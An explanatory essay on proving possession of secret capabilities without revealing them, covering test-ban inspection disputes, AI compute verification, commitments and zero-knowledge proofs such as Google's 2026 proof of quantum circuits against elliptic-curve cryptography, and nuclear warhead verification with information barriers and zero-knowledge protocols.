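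In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, the Americans had wanted 10 to 12 since 1959 and came down to seven soon after the Soviet offer. This reduction seems more likely to reflect bargaining than advances in seismology. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that the Kennedy administration disagreed internally about how many inspections it needed.

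The two governments also disagreed about how inspections would work, so the numbers were not the only obstacle to a ban. The State Department's *338. Editorial Note* records that on 15 July Khrushchev withdrew his offer and said he would permit no inspections. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests and banned only those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where the parties did not need inspectors.

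Opponents of a complete test ban could point out that a state might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, though experts disagreed about how practical this was. *The politics of verification* (1993), a paper on later test-ban negotiations, argues that opponents exaggerated such uncertainties and that progress was slow mainly because American administrations did not want further limits. Coe and Vaynman, by contrast, think domestic opposition matters because inspections intrusive enough to satisfy hawks would expose too much. The 1963 talks offer some support for both views. The number of inspections the Americans demanded changed with politics, but according to a study from the research institute SIPRI, the Soviets had long regarded inspection without disarmament as close to espionage.

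The required standard can also rise with a change of government. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* describes how the Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with a stricter one, "effective" verification, which put more emphasis on inspections inside the other country. Daley expects similar disputes over AI, in which opponents of an agreement present every conceivable evasion as proof that nobody can verify it. If they succeed, inspectors need more access, which again increases the fear of espionage.

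### Separating the signal from the secret

The strongest reply to this pessimism is that technology can let a verifier check compliance without learning the secret. Negotiators managed something close to this in the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept such inspections either. The Americans then proposed access to a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

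According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), inspectors under the treaty also used radiation detectors to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, but the detectors could distinguish them by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Better equipment was part of the reason for the agreement, but Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their generals opposed inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

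Engineers have since developed several versions of the idea, including information barriers, which show a nuclear inspector only a pass or a fail, and monitoring systems for AI chips. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes equipment that rival states could quickly add to existing data centres. States can also reduce what close monitoring would expose by building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends.

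Daley accepts the goal, which he calls filterability, but thinks nobody yet knows whether it is achievable for AI computing against a hostile state. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says it is cautiously optimistic about AI verification, but doubts that tools developed by industry will give the protection states demand in arms control.

Even a perfect filter has to let the answer through, and the answer may reveal the secret. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs to check whether a hidden system meets a public specification. But if only one possible system fits the specification, the verifier could in principle reconstruct it from the specification alone. Suppose B asks whether A's model finds submarines by the heat of their wakes. A truthful "yes" would reveal the method. B could instead ask only whether A can locate a submarine, which would keep the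 method hidden.

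## Proving a secret discovery without revealing the method

A prover who wants to answer only the agreed question can use two cryptographic tools, the commitment and the zero-knowledge proof. Google used both in March 2026 to announce a less resource-intensive way for a future quantum computer to break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin. Its researchers published the computing resources the attack would need, proved that they had a method for the most demanding step, and kept the method secret. Two months later, a researcher in France published a method that needs about the same resources.

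### Commitments

A commitment is a published value that fixes a secret without revealing it. A reader's comment on Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* (2026), a computer scientist's blog post about the Google result, gives an early example. The physicist Robert Hooke first published his law of springs as an anagram. The letters were hard to decode, but when he gave the solution two years later, he could show that he had already known the law. An anagram is a weak commitment because the same letters may spell more than one sentence.

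Modern commitments usually rely on a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any length into a short string. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to find two files with the same string.

In October 2017, researchers announced that a software library from the chipmaker Infineon had produced millions of weak encryption keys, but they withheld their attack method until a conference. In *Reconstructing ROCA*, the cryptographers Bernstein and Lange (2017) describe working out an attack themselves in the meantime. At each stage they posted a hash of their findings on Twitter. Anyone who later received the findings could hash them and confirm that the two had written them by the date of the post.

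But a hash shows only that the secret has not changed. The hash of a worthless file looks just like the hash of a working attack, so a sceptic needs other evidence that the contents are valuable.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can supply that reason without revealing the contents. Scientific American's *Hidden Proof* (2026) gives the example of someone who proves that they know the solution to a sudoku without giving any of it away. In a sudoku, every row, column and three-by-three box must contain the digits 1 to 9, and the puzzle comes with some of the digits already printed. One way to carry out the proof is this:

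1. The prover relabels the digits at random, so that every 1 might become a 7 and every 2 a 4, and commits separately to each of the 81 squares in the relabelled solution. Each hash also covers a long random number. Without it, the verifier could hash all nine digits and see which one matched.
2. The verifier picks one of 28 checks at random: one of the nine rows, nine columns or nine boxes, or the set of squares whose digits are printed in the puzzle.
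3. The prover reveals only those squares. A row, column or box must contain nine different digits. The printed squares must match the puzzle under a single relabelling.
4. They start again with a new relabelling, as many times as the verifier likes.

A prover who has the solution will always pass, a property called completeness. Soundness means that a false claim passes only with negligible probability. A prover without a solution must fail at least one of the 28 checks, so the chance of passing a round is at most 27/28, or about 96 per cent. The chance of passing all of 600 rounds is below one in a billion.

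The third property, zero knowledge, holds because the verifier sees only nine digits in random order, or the printed digits under a random relabelling. The verifier could have produced either without the prover's help, so it learns only that the puzzle has a solution and that the prover knows it.

Zero-knowledge proofs date from the 1980s, and in theory they can cover any claim whose evidence a computer can check quickly. For software flaws, the obstacle has been the size of the proof, which must account for every step the program takes while an exploit runs. In *Cheesecloth*, Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) present a tool that takes a program's public source code and a secret exploit, and proves that the exploit triggers a flaw. They used it on old versions of three widely used pieces of software. One of the flaws was Heartbleed, an error that made the encryption library OpenSSL leak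 private data.

These flaws were already public, so the proofs showed that the technique was feasible but didn't protect a real secret. The proofs also had to avoid giving clues about the flaw. Some earlier tools required the prover to publish a limit on how many times each loop in the program would run, which could help someone find it. Cheesecloth removes that clue, but the verifier still learns which program is vulnerable and the broad type of flaw, and the PHP case showed that a program's name can be a large part of the secret.

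### Google's proof, step by step

Bitcoin and many other systems use elliptic-curve cryptography. A private key is a very large number, and the owner computes the matching public key, a point on a curve, by adding a fixed point to itself that many times. Ordinary computers can't feasibly work back from the point to the number, but a large and reliable enough quantum computer could do it with Shor's 1994 algorithm.

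The size of the quantum computer depends partly on how many qubits of memory the calculation needs. The running time depends mostly on the number of Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive basic operation. Most of the gates are used to add points on the curve. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues keep secret two circuits for a single point addition, one that saves qubits and one that saves gates. Each circuit is a list of up to 17 million operations, all of which an ordinary computer can simulate.

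Google published a checking program that does four things with a secret circuit:

1. It computes the circuit's hash and publishes it as a commitment.
2. It feeds the circuit into a second hash function and turns the output into 9,024 test inputs. This replaces the sudoku verifier who picks a check at random. Google couldn't write a circuit to suit a few easy inputs, because any change to the circuit produces a new set.
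3. It simulates the circuit on every input, and stops if a single answer is wrong.
4. It counts the qubits and gates, and stops if they exceed the published limits.

Anybody who had the circuit could run this program. Google ran it inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that produces a short proof that a program ran correctly on a hidden input. Google then published the program, the hash, the limits and the proof. One of Aaronson's readers objected that the hash might belong to something other than the circuit Google described. Craig Gidney, one of the Google researchers, replied that the proof shows that the hash belongs to the circuit that passed the tests.

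The first circuit needs at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and the second at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates. To get from there to a full attack, Babbush and colleagues count the point additions. Shor's algorithm works through two 256-bit numbers, here 16 bits at a time, which takes 32 additions. A table lookup replaces the first, and extra work on an ordinary computer makes the last three unnecessary, leaving 28. Each also needs 3 × 2¹⁶ gates, or about 197,000, to look up the point it will add. The total for the first circuit is

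28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608) ≈ 81 million gates

Google rounded this up to a limit of 90 million. The second circuit comes to about 64 million, under a limit of 70 million. A full attack also needs 16 more qubits than a single addition. The best earlier gate estimate was about 200 million, with roughly twice as many qubits.

### What 9,024 correct answers show

If a circuit gives the wrong answer on a fraction ε of all inputs, its chance of passing every test is (1 − ε)⁹⁰²⁴.

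| Share of inputs the circuit gets wrong | Chance of passing all 9,024 tests |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 2⁻¹³⁰ |
| 0.1% | about 0.00012 |
| 0.01% | about 0.41 |

A circuit that is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs has practically no chance of passing, while one that is wrong on 0.01 per cent passes two times in five. The chance in the middle row, about one in 8,300, is for a single attempt. A prover can try again by adding two operations that cancel each other out, so that the circuit works exactly as before but has a different hash and faces 9,024 new inputs.

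*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest that uses the same kind of test, in which contestants can search through such variants for one that passes. Someone with a circuit that is wrong on 0.1 per cent of inputs would need to try about 8,300 variants on average, which is feasible. At 1 per cent, the search would take about 2¹³⁰ variants, which is infeasible. So the proof supports Google's claim that its circuits are right on at least 99 per cent of inputs, but not a much stronger claim.

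Shor's algorithm tolerates occasional errors, and Babbush and colleagues argue that if 1 per cent of the values are wrong, it will fail at most 1 per cent of the time. The consultancy Symbolic Software objects in *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* that they did not explain how errors build up over 28 additions. If the errors simply accumulate, all 28 additions will be right about 75 per cent of the time. This gap seems minor, because an attacker whose run failed could try again.

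The gap between the circuit and a working machine is much larger. Google estimates that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could carry out the attack, in about nine minutes if the machine had done the first half of the calculation in advance. This assumes that hardware can keep errors to about one in a thousand operations at that scale, which nobody has demonstrated. The proof doesn't cover the estimate or its assumptions, and it doesn't establish when a large enough quantum computer will exist. Bischoff reports in the Scientific American article *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs* that the record in July 2026 was just under 100 logical qubits, the error-corrected kind that the circuits need.

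*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, showed that errors in the checking program let false claims pass. Google fixed the errors in April, and its scientific claims were unaffected. Trail of Bits concluded that these proofs don't eliminate trust, because the verifier has to rely on programming languages, compilers and proof software instead of a physicist's word. The soundness of Google's proof also rests on elliptic curves, which its creators found ironic, because somebody with a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge it.

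### How long the secret lasted

*Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 1 June 2026) presents two circuits for the same calculation, with code. They need about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's but 6.5 to 10 per cent fewer Toffoli gates. Contestants in ECDSA.Fail then improved on both.

| Circuit for one point addition | Made public | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
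|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | Limits only, March | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewest gates | Limits only, March | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | In full, June | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | In full, June | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| ECDSA.Fail, version adapted to the full attack | In full, September | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

The dates suggest that Google's algorithm stayed secret for about two months, longer than the "only a few days" Bischoff reported. According to its archive entry, the paper by Babbush and colleagues arrived on 30 March, and Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, counts 63 days from then until Schrottenloher's paper. According to Trail of Bits, another group published a space-saving method for one part of the calculation within days of the announcement,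 but Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher on being the first to match Google's circuits.

Some experts guessed the general approach much sooner. By 2 April, Marcel Tiepelt had written on a cryptography mailing list, in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google*, that the numbers were "not so surprising" and that Google had probably used optimisations similar to earlier ones. Gidney later confirmed in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) that the main idea was already in print. He explained that multiplication is the part of a point addition that uses the most computing resources. Four months before the proof, Google's researchers had published a more compact multiplication method in a paper on a different quantum algorithm.

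The technique speeds up division by splitting Euclid's algorithm, which finds common divisors, into two stages. The circuit first runs the algorithm and records only its choices, then replays the record to multiply or divide. This takes less memory than doing both stages at once. Schrottenloher read the earlier paper and applied the idea to elliptic curves. Gidney had expected this, and wrote that secrets are "contagious" because keeping one often means keeping another.

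In 2017, the cryptographers Bernstein and Lange took only a week to reconstruct the unpublished attack on Infineon's keys, and they had the main ideas within a day. The researchers who announced the weakness had released a tool that let people test whether their own keys were affected. Its source code showed that an affected key always leaves a remainder of 1 or 10 when divided by 11, whereas sound keys are spread evenly over ten remainders. From patterns like this, Bernstein and Lange inferred how Infineon's library chose its numbers. The tool helped owners of weak keys, but it also revealed the most important part of the method. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this leak, though it can't conceal anything in papers the prover has already published.

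### Gidney's objections and Google's case

Gidney had agreed to the proof partly because he had always wanted to publish one. By June he thought researchers should "just publish openly", and he gave three reasons to expect that such discoveries won't stay secret, even when no earlier paper reveals them.

Announcing a secret solution draws attention to the problem. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and Gidney thinks such an announcement could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. The ECDSA.Fail contest partly supports this. It began on 30 May as a direct result of Google's paper, and more than a hundred people took part, most of them using AI agents. But they did not uncover the secret. Long and colleagues found no sign in the contest's records that any AI agent had thought of applying the two-stage technique to elliptic curves before Schrottenloher published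 it. The contest was then only a few days old, so this is weak evidence of what the agents could have done with more time. Schrottenloher was a specialist who had already published on the same problem, and he might have made the discovery without the publicity.

Gidney also argues that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it. He cites George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. Google's announcement revealed more than the existence of a solution, because it included precise resource requirements. Trail of Bits pointed out that one well-known way of doing the division adds about 512 qubits. Anyone trying to match Google's figure of 1,175 qubits would know they had to remove that overhead or use another method.

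Google could have revealed less about its design to rivals by proving looser limits. A proof of at most 2,000 qubits and 4 million gates per addition would have implied a full attack with about 118 million gates, still far below the earlier estimate of 200 million. Defenders would have known less accurately how much time they had left, though perhaps accurately enough to start replacing their cryptography.

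The last objection is that criminals and spies can learn from a proof whom to threaten, even though it doesn't reveal the solution. Gidney thought it would be "idiotic" to announce sole possession of such a method if the necessary quantum computers already existed. In 2026 nobody could have used the method straight away, so this risk was small. The benefit of secrecy was also small, because attackers without a quantum computer lost nothing by waiting two months.

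Google justified the proof by pointing to the harm the alternatives might do. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026), two Google research leaders said they had consulted the US government and wanted to avoid giving attackers a roadmap. They also worried about making the claim without evidence. A cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence, so an unsupported claim that somebody can break it is itself a kind of attack. Saying nothing could also do harm, since people who overestimate the difficulty of an attack may put off replacing vulnerable systems.

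Google has a strong case for publishing a proof rather than an unsupported announcement. An announcement alone would have attracted just as much attention, given the same hint and identified the same people, but sceptics could have dismissed it as marketing. The proof seems to have persuaded people who would otherwise have hesitated. Symbolic Software disliked being asked to rely on circuits it could not examine, and it feared that less credible groups would follow Google's example. It still advised its clients to design all new systems to withstand quantum computers.

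Open publication is harder to argue against. Publishing the circuits would have given defenders the same warning and let other researchers check and improve the work immediately. Withholding them gained Google 63 days of secrecy. Cryptographers whom Aaronson respected told him that decades of experience favored publishing. Trail of Bits did not say whether Google was right to withhold the circuits, but it argued that a proof cannot replace the eventual release of technical details, which defenders also need.

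The improvement might have stayed secret longer after the proof if Google had not already published the multiplication technique. Gidney found the improvement about a year before his June post, so it stayed secret for roughly ten months before the announcement and only two months after it. This fits his view that announcements attract competitors, but the key technique was also unpublished for more than half of those ten months. A single case can't separate the effect of the announcement from the effect of publishing the technique.

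### A state with a secret capability

State A could prove to state B that it had a secret capability while avoiding some of the attention that Google attracted. Google's proof is a file that anybody can check, whereas the sudoku proof is a conversation that convinces only the verifier who chose the questions. A record of the conversation wouldn't convince a third party, since the prover and verifier could have agreed on the questions beforehand. A could therefore convince B, or an ally, in private, which would help to keep other countries from copying the capability.

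The hint that a solution exists is a more serious problem for a state. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated how much uranium-235 a chain reaction would need, but did not publish the answer. Aaronson thought of them when he first heard of Google's plan. Even if zero-knowledge proofs had existed then, one would have been a poor way to announce their result, because it would have revealed what a rival would have wanted to know, that the amount was small enough to make a bomb conceivable. The same problem applies to a submarine-finding model that B could evade by changing its patrol routes.

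A zero-knowledge proof is more useful when a rival needs the method to respond. A rival that learned that Google's circuits existed still had to design its own without seeing how Google had done it. How long that takes depends on how much of what the rival needs is public. Schrottenloher needed only published papers and an ordinary computer. Someone trying to copy a submarine-finding model might also need years of sonar recordings, which A would presumably keep secret.

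Pressure on the holder probably matters less for a state than for a company. Foreign intelligence services already know which agencies break codes or track submarines, and those agencies have guards and security checks. A spy could still learn from a proof which programme was worth penetrating. Keeping quiet can also reveal something. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation who worked on the Google paper, expects the best attacks on cryptography to go unpublished from now on. realmscape's *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits “private”* quotes him as saying that a blackout in academic publications "would be a tell-tale sign".

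An agency could use a tool like Cheesecloth to prove that it has a working software exploit without revealing it. It would normally have to name the program, which would tell a rival where to search. But in principle it could prove that it has an exploit for at least one program on a list of fifty, and the rival would then have to search all fifty. This proof would be larger and take more computation, and a threat against an unnamed target may be less frightening.

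Google's checking program could calculate the right answer to every point addition, so the proof needed no information from anybody else. The owner of a submarine-finding model would lack that advantage, because no program can calculate where B's submarines are. A could prove that a hidden model turned certain sonar recordings into a certain position, but the proof would be just as valid if A had forged the recordings to fit a position supplied by a spy. To rule out forgery, B would have to know where the recordings came from or provide its own test.

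## Checking a secret object: information barriers in nuclear verification

Nuclear inspectors face much the same problem as state B. No calculation can show whether a sealed container holds a warhead, so someone has to measure the object inside, and the most convincing measurements would also reveal its design. Researchers have been looking for a way around this since 1963, according to MIT News' *A novel approach to a longstanding challenge in nuclear arms control*.

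Arms control treaties have mostly avoided the problem by counting missiles and bombers. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026, worked this way. It did not track warheads after they were taken off missiles, so neither side could tell whether the other had destroyed them or put them in storage. A treaty that required states to destroy warheads would give them a reason to hand over fakes and keep the real ones. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017) describe two possible kinds of fake in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique*. One has the right shape but contains less valuable material, such as reactor-grade plutonium. The other contains the right plutonium, but in rough slabs that would never explode properly.

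The owner, or host, cannot simply open the container, because the warhead's design would help other countries build a bomb and could reveal the warhead's weaknesses to an enemy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids its nuclear-armed members to help others acquire nuclear weapons, so a host could not lawfully show the design to inspectors from a country without such weapons, however much it trusted them.

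### Inside an information barrier

An information barrier is equipment and procedure that measure a secret object but show the inspector only a pass or a fail. Britain and Norway began building one together in 2007. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes how it works:

1. The object stays in a sealed container.
2. A germanium detector measures the energies of the gamma rays that come out. Each radioactive isotope, or variant of an element, gives off gamma rays at its own set of energies, so the readings identify the material.
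3. An electronic unit records the energies, and its software compares them with those of the material that the host has declared.
4. A green light means that the declared material is there. A red light means that it is missing or that there is too little of it.
5. The unit deletes the readings as soon as it has shown the result.

The parties have to fix the pass threshold in advance. Suppose a secret quantity could have any of 100 values, and the inspector could choose a new threshold before each test. Each result would halve the possibilities, so seven tests would be enough to find the exact value. With one fixed threshold, the inspector learns only whether the value is above or below it, however often they repeat the test.

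### Attributes and templates

The barrier can check for agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. This method needs no real warhead for comparison, but it makes cheating easier to plan. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, point out that once the parties set the thresholds, the host knows exactly how far it can cheat without being caught. If the barrier requires at least two kilograms of plutonium and a warhead contains four, the host could hold back almost half and still pass. The list of attributes may itself be sensitive, and an object that isn't a warhead could have every attribute on the list.

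The alternative is to compare the object with a template, a warhead that the inspector already accepts as genuine. This comparison can show that material is missing and can tell one type of warhead from another. But it needs a much more detailed measurement, so more secret information has to be protected, and inspectors first have to obtain a genuine warhead. Vavrek and colleagues suggest that inspectors arrive unannounced at a randomly chosen missile base and pick a warhead from a missile on active duty. To defeat this, a host would have to keep fakes on many of its missiles, which would weaken its nuclear deterrent.

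### What the two initiatives built

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, began the Trilateral Initiative to find out whether the agency could monitor material from dismantled weapons without learning weapon secrets. *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001) explains that this would be simple if the owner first processed the material until it had no secret properties left. But an inspector would then struggle to tell whether the material had ever been in a warhead.

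The partners designed a barrier that checked three attributes, so that they could accept plutonium that was still secret. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, published by VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, lists these as the presence of plutonium, its mass and its mix of isotopes. Weapons-grade plutonium is at least 93 per cent plutonium-239. A large enough lump of it would presumably have passed whatever its shape, but this mattered less here because the aim was to put the material under guard.

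The partners also drafted a model legal agreement, and Shea and Rockwood write in *Nuclear Disarmament* that future treaties could still use it. The project ended in 2002 without the IAEA taking on the job. Shea, who had run the IAEA's office for the project, recalled that new governments in both countries decided to "call it a success, and walk away". Scientists kept working on the equipment and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

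Britain and Norway tested their own barrier in June 2009, in an exercise about an imaginary treaty. Norway played Torland, a nuclear power dismantling one of its ten remaining bombs, and Britain played the inspectors from Luvania, which had none. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The inspectors used the barrier four times as the bomb moved through the dismantling process, and each time it detected the cobalt.

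The work around the barrier was harder. The hosts took away phones and watches, handed out numbered notepads and read every note before it left the building. The inspectors sealed doors and containers with tags containing glitter in glue, which forms a random pattern that is hard to reproduce, and later compared photographs to see whether anyone had swapped a tag. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal. At times there were too few hosts to watch everybody, and some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised. Both teams still reported high confidence that they had met their obligations, which suggests that good relations can substitute for some evidence.

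The seals and the barrier could show that the same radioactive object had gone through the whole process, but no measurement in the exercise could confirm that the object was a bomb to begin with. Norway and the United Kingdom called this the "initialization problem" and left it unsolved.

A second exercise, in 2010, went worse. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the British hosts were told to put security first and would not discuss how the weapon container was built, so the Norwegian inspectors could not judge whether their seals would hold or whether somebody could fool the radiation detector. The inspectors also left unsure how the building they had visited fitted into the dismantling process.

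In 2012 the partners tested the barrier on real plutonium at Dounreay, in Scotland, using samples of a few hundred grams. It now checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold. They improved its accuracy and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples, but they described it as a research tool and warned that using it in a real inspection would be challenging.

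### The double trust problem

A pass or fail result is of little use to anyone who distrusts the device that produced it. The host must confirm that the device leaks no secrets, a check Glaser and colleagues call certification, and the inspector must confirm that its results are correct, which they call authentication.

The two checks interfere with each other. Given the box overnight, the inspectors could add a hidden memory chip and collect the readings later, and the host could add a switch that turned the light green on command. The inspectors would most like to take the box apart just after a measurement, but that is when the host has most reason to refuse, because secret data might still be inside.

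Britain and Norway reduced the problem by building the electronics from ordinary commercial parts in replaceable modules. Before a test, the inspectors can ask the host to swap any module and then examine the one removed. Suppose the host supplies ten copies of a module and has rigged one. If the inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and examine the other nine, the rigged copy has a one in ten chance of going unexamined.

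This works only if an examination would find the tampering. Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, warn that an adversary can alter hardware at a scale smaller than a single transistor. Software is hard to check too. Britain and Norway wrote their software twice, once in a high-level language and once in code much closer to the processor's instructions, to see which would be easier to authenticate. Vavrek and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever prove an electronic barrier free of hidden functions.

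### A detector that starts with the answer

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published a zero-knowledge protocol for comparing two objects, to try to remove the need for the box. In their protocol, the secret measurement never exists on its own. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, a set of slides by Glaser and Goldston (2015), describes the method. A beam of neutrons passes through each object to an array of detectors behind it. Unprotected, the counts would form an image of the warhead, like an X-ray. The host therefore preloads the detectors with the negative of that image, so that a genuine warhead fills it in and leaves a blank picture.

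Suppose the parties agree that every detector should end with 5,000 counts, the number it would record with no object in the way. A true warhead lets through enough neutrons to add 1,800 counts at one detector, so the host secretly preloads that detector with 3,200. After the test it shows about 5,000. Neutron counts vary at random, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the expected count, here about 71. If a fake lets through enough neutrons to add 2,100 counts there, the detector shows about 5,300. The excess of 300 is about four standard deviations. A genuine warhead would produce an excess that large by chance less than once in 10,000 readings.

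The inspector learns nothing about a genuine warhead from the total, because every genuine warhead would give the same total. If a different design let 2,500 counts through, the host would preload 2,500 to reach it. The inspector knew before the test that an honest host's detectors would end near 5,000.

The random variation must also not reveal anything about the warhead. If the host could set the preload to exactly 3,200, only the warhead's 1,800 counts would vary, with a standard deviation of about 42. An inspector who saw enough repeated tests could measure that standard deviation, square it and recover the secret 1,800. The host avoids this by preloading the detectors with neutrons, so that the preload varies too. The combined standard deviation is then 71 for any design.

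A dishonest host could preload 2,900, so that the fake's 2,100 would also bring the total to 5,000. To prevent this, the inspector decides at the last moment which preloaded array goes behind the candidate and which goes behind the reference warhead. If the false array ends up behind the reference warhead, the detector shows 2,900 + 1,800 = 4,700, 300 too few. With one candidate and one reference, the host has an even chance of escaping each round and a one-in-32 chance of escaping five in a row.

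The parties can also test many warheads at once. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, worked out the host's best way to cheat when there are *n* items including the reference. It presents *n* − 1 fakes with matching false preloads and one honest preload for the reference. The honest preload has a 1/*n* chance of reaching the right place. If a mismatch would still pass with probability β, the host escapes with probability

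1/*n* + β(1 − 1/*n*)

For ten items and a β of 0.1, this is 0.19. A second independent round would bring it down to about 4 per cent.

### What the weapons laboratories objected to

A panel from the American weapons laboratories examined the protocol soon after its publication. In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) thought the inspector's last-minute choice was one of the protocol's best ideas and could be useful with other kinds of equipment. The choice gives the inspector some confidence without access to the secret measurement.

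But the comparison shows only that the objects are alike, and they could all be empty containers. At every inspection, the inspector still needs a reference warhead with a trustworthy history, so the initialization problem remains.

Marleau and colleagues also found that mistakes could expose the secret. If the neutron generator failed to start, the detector in the example would show its preload of 3,200, and anybody could subtract that from 5,000 to recover the secret. If the warhead stood slightly out of place, its edges would appear in the picture. A misalignment too small to notice in one test might become visible over many. Any inspector would want to see a demonstration that the system rejects fakes, but even a successful one would reveal part of the preload.

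The panel suggested pooling the detectors before the inspector reads them, so that nobody could tell where each reading came from. Glaser and Goldston proposed a physical commitment, in which the detectors are photographed after the test but the film is left undeveloped. The host examines the detectors in private and releases them only if they show nothing secret. The inspector can then compare them with the developed film to confirm that the host has not altered them. This protects an honest host from revealing secrets by accident, but a dishonest host could claim an accident whenever a fake was about to fail.

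### The Princeton and MIT experiments

Philippe and colleagues built a small version of the system at Princeton in 2016. Its detectors were glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid. A neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble, which stays until someone compresses the gel. The tube therefore holds the preloaded bubbles and adds new ones without electronics, though the team used a camera and software to count them.

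Two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a metal hood represented the warhead, with seven detectors behind them. The team tested four fakes and one arrangement identical to the reference, repeating each test ten times to reach an expected total of 1,191 bubbles per detector.

| Object under the hood | Chance that a genuine object would look at least this different |
|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 47% |
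| Cubes swapped from left to right | Less than one in a trillion |
| One steel cube added | Less than one in a trillion |
| One steel cube removed | Less than one in a trillion |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

Whether the last fake is caught depends on the alarm setting. It would have passed if the parties had agreed to reject only results that a genuine object would produce less than 1 per cent of the time. A stricter setting would catch it but would also reject more genuine warheads. More bubbles or more tests would help, though Marleau and colleagues warned that each measurement on a real warhead could take from tens of minutes to hours.

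The experiment used no nuclear material and tested only one angle and one neutron energy. Isotopes are also hard to tell apart with the fast neutrons it used, so a host might replace weapons-grade plutonium with a cheaper grade. Glaser and Goldston proposed adding a second beam of slower neutrons, and simulated this on plutonium spheres with 93.7 and 81.2 per cent plutonium-239.

In *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues at MIT (2016) instead propose a method based on how the nuclei of different isotopes absorb high-energy photons. An intense beam of these photons passes through the warhead. Each isotope absorbs photons at its own particular energies, so fewer photons at those energies reach the other side. The beam then hits a foil containing the same isotopes, which absorb some of the remaining photons and re-emit them towards the detectors.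 The host keeps the thickness of the foil secret.

Suppose the warhead lets through 40 per cent of the photons at one of these energies, and the foil would give 10 counts a second with no warhead in the way. The inspector measures 4 counts a second. A warhead that let through 80 per cent, with a foil that gave 5, would produce the same result. The inspector therefore cannot recover the design from the result, but can compare the result with the template's, as long as nobody changes the foil between the two tests. Repeating the test from random angles makes it harder to cheat with an object that has the right materials in the wrong shape.

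In a simulation based on a Soviet warhead, two measurements of 21 seconds each detected the standard fakes with a probability above 99.9 per cent, according to MIT News. Vavrek and colleagues then tested the core measurement on real objects. They used plates of depleted uranium between sheets of plastic to represent the genuine warhead, and replaced some or all of the uranium with lead to make the fakes. In four comparisons, the fakes differed from the template by 4.6 to 10.7 standard deviations, while a genuine object differed by 1.7. An alarm threshold of three standard deviations correctly separated the fakes from the genuine object. At a threshold of five, which they suggest for a treaty that requires very few false alarms, the fake with half its uranium replaced by lead would have passed.

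Real warheads are much thicker than these plates. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million could check a uranium design in 15 to 20 minutes per angle, but that the hardest plutonium design would take about five hours. They did not test fakes with the wrong shape.

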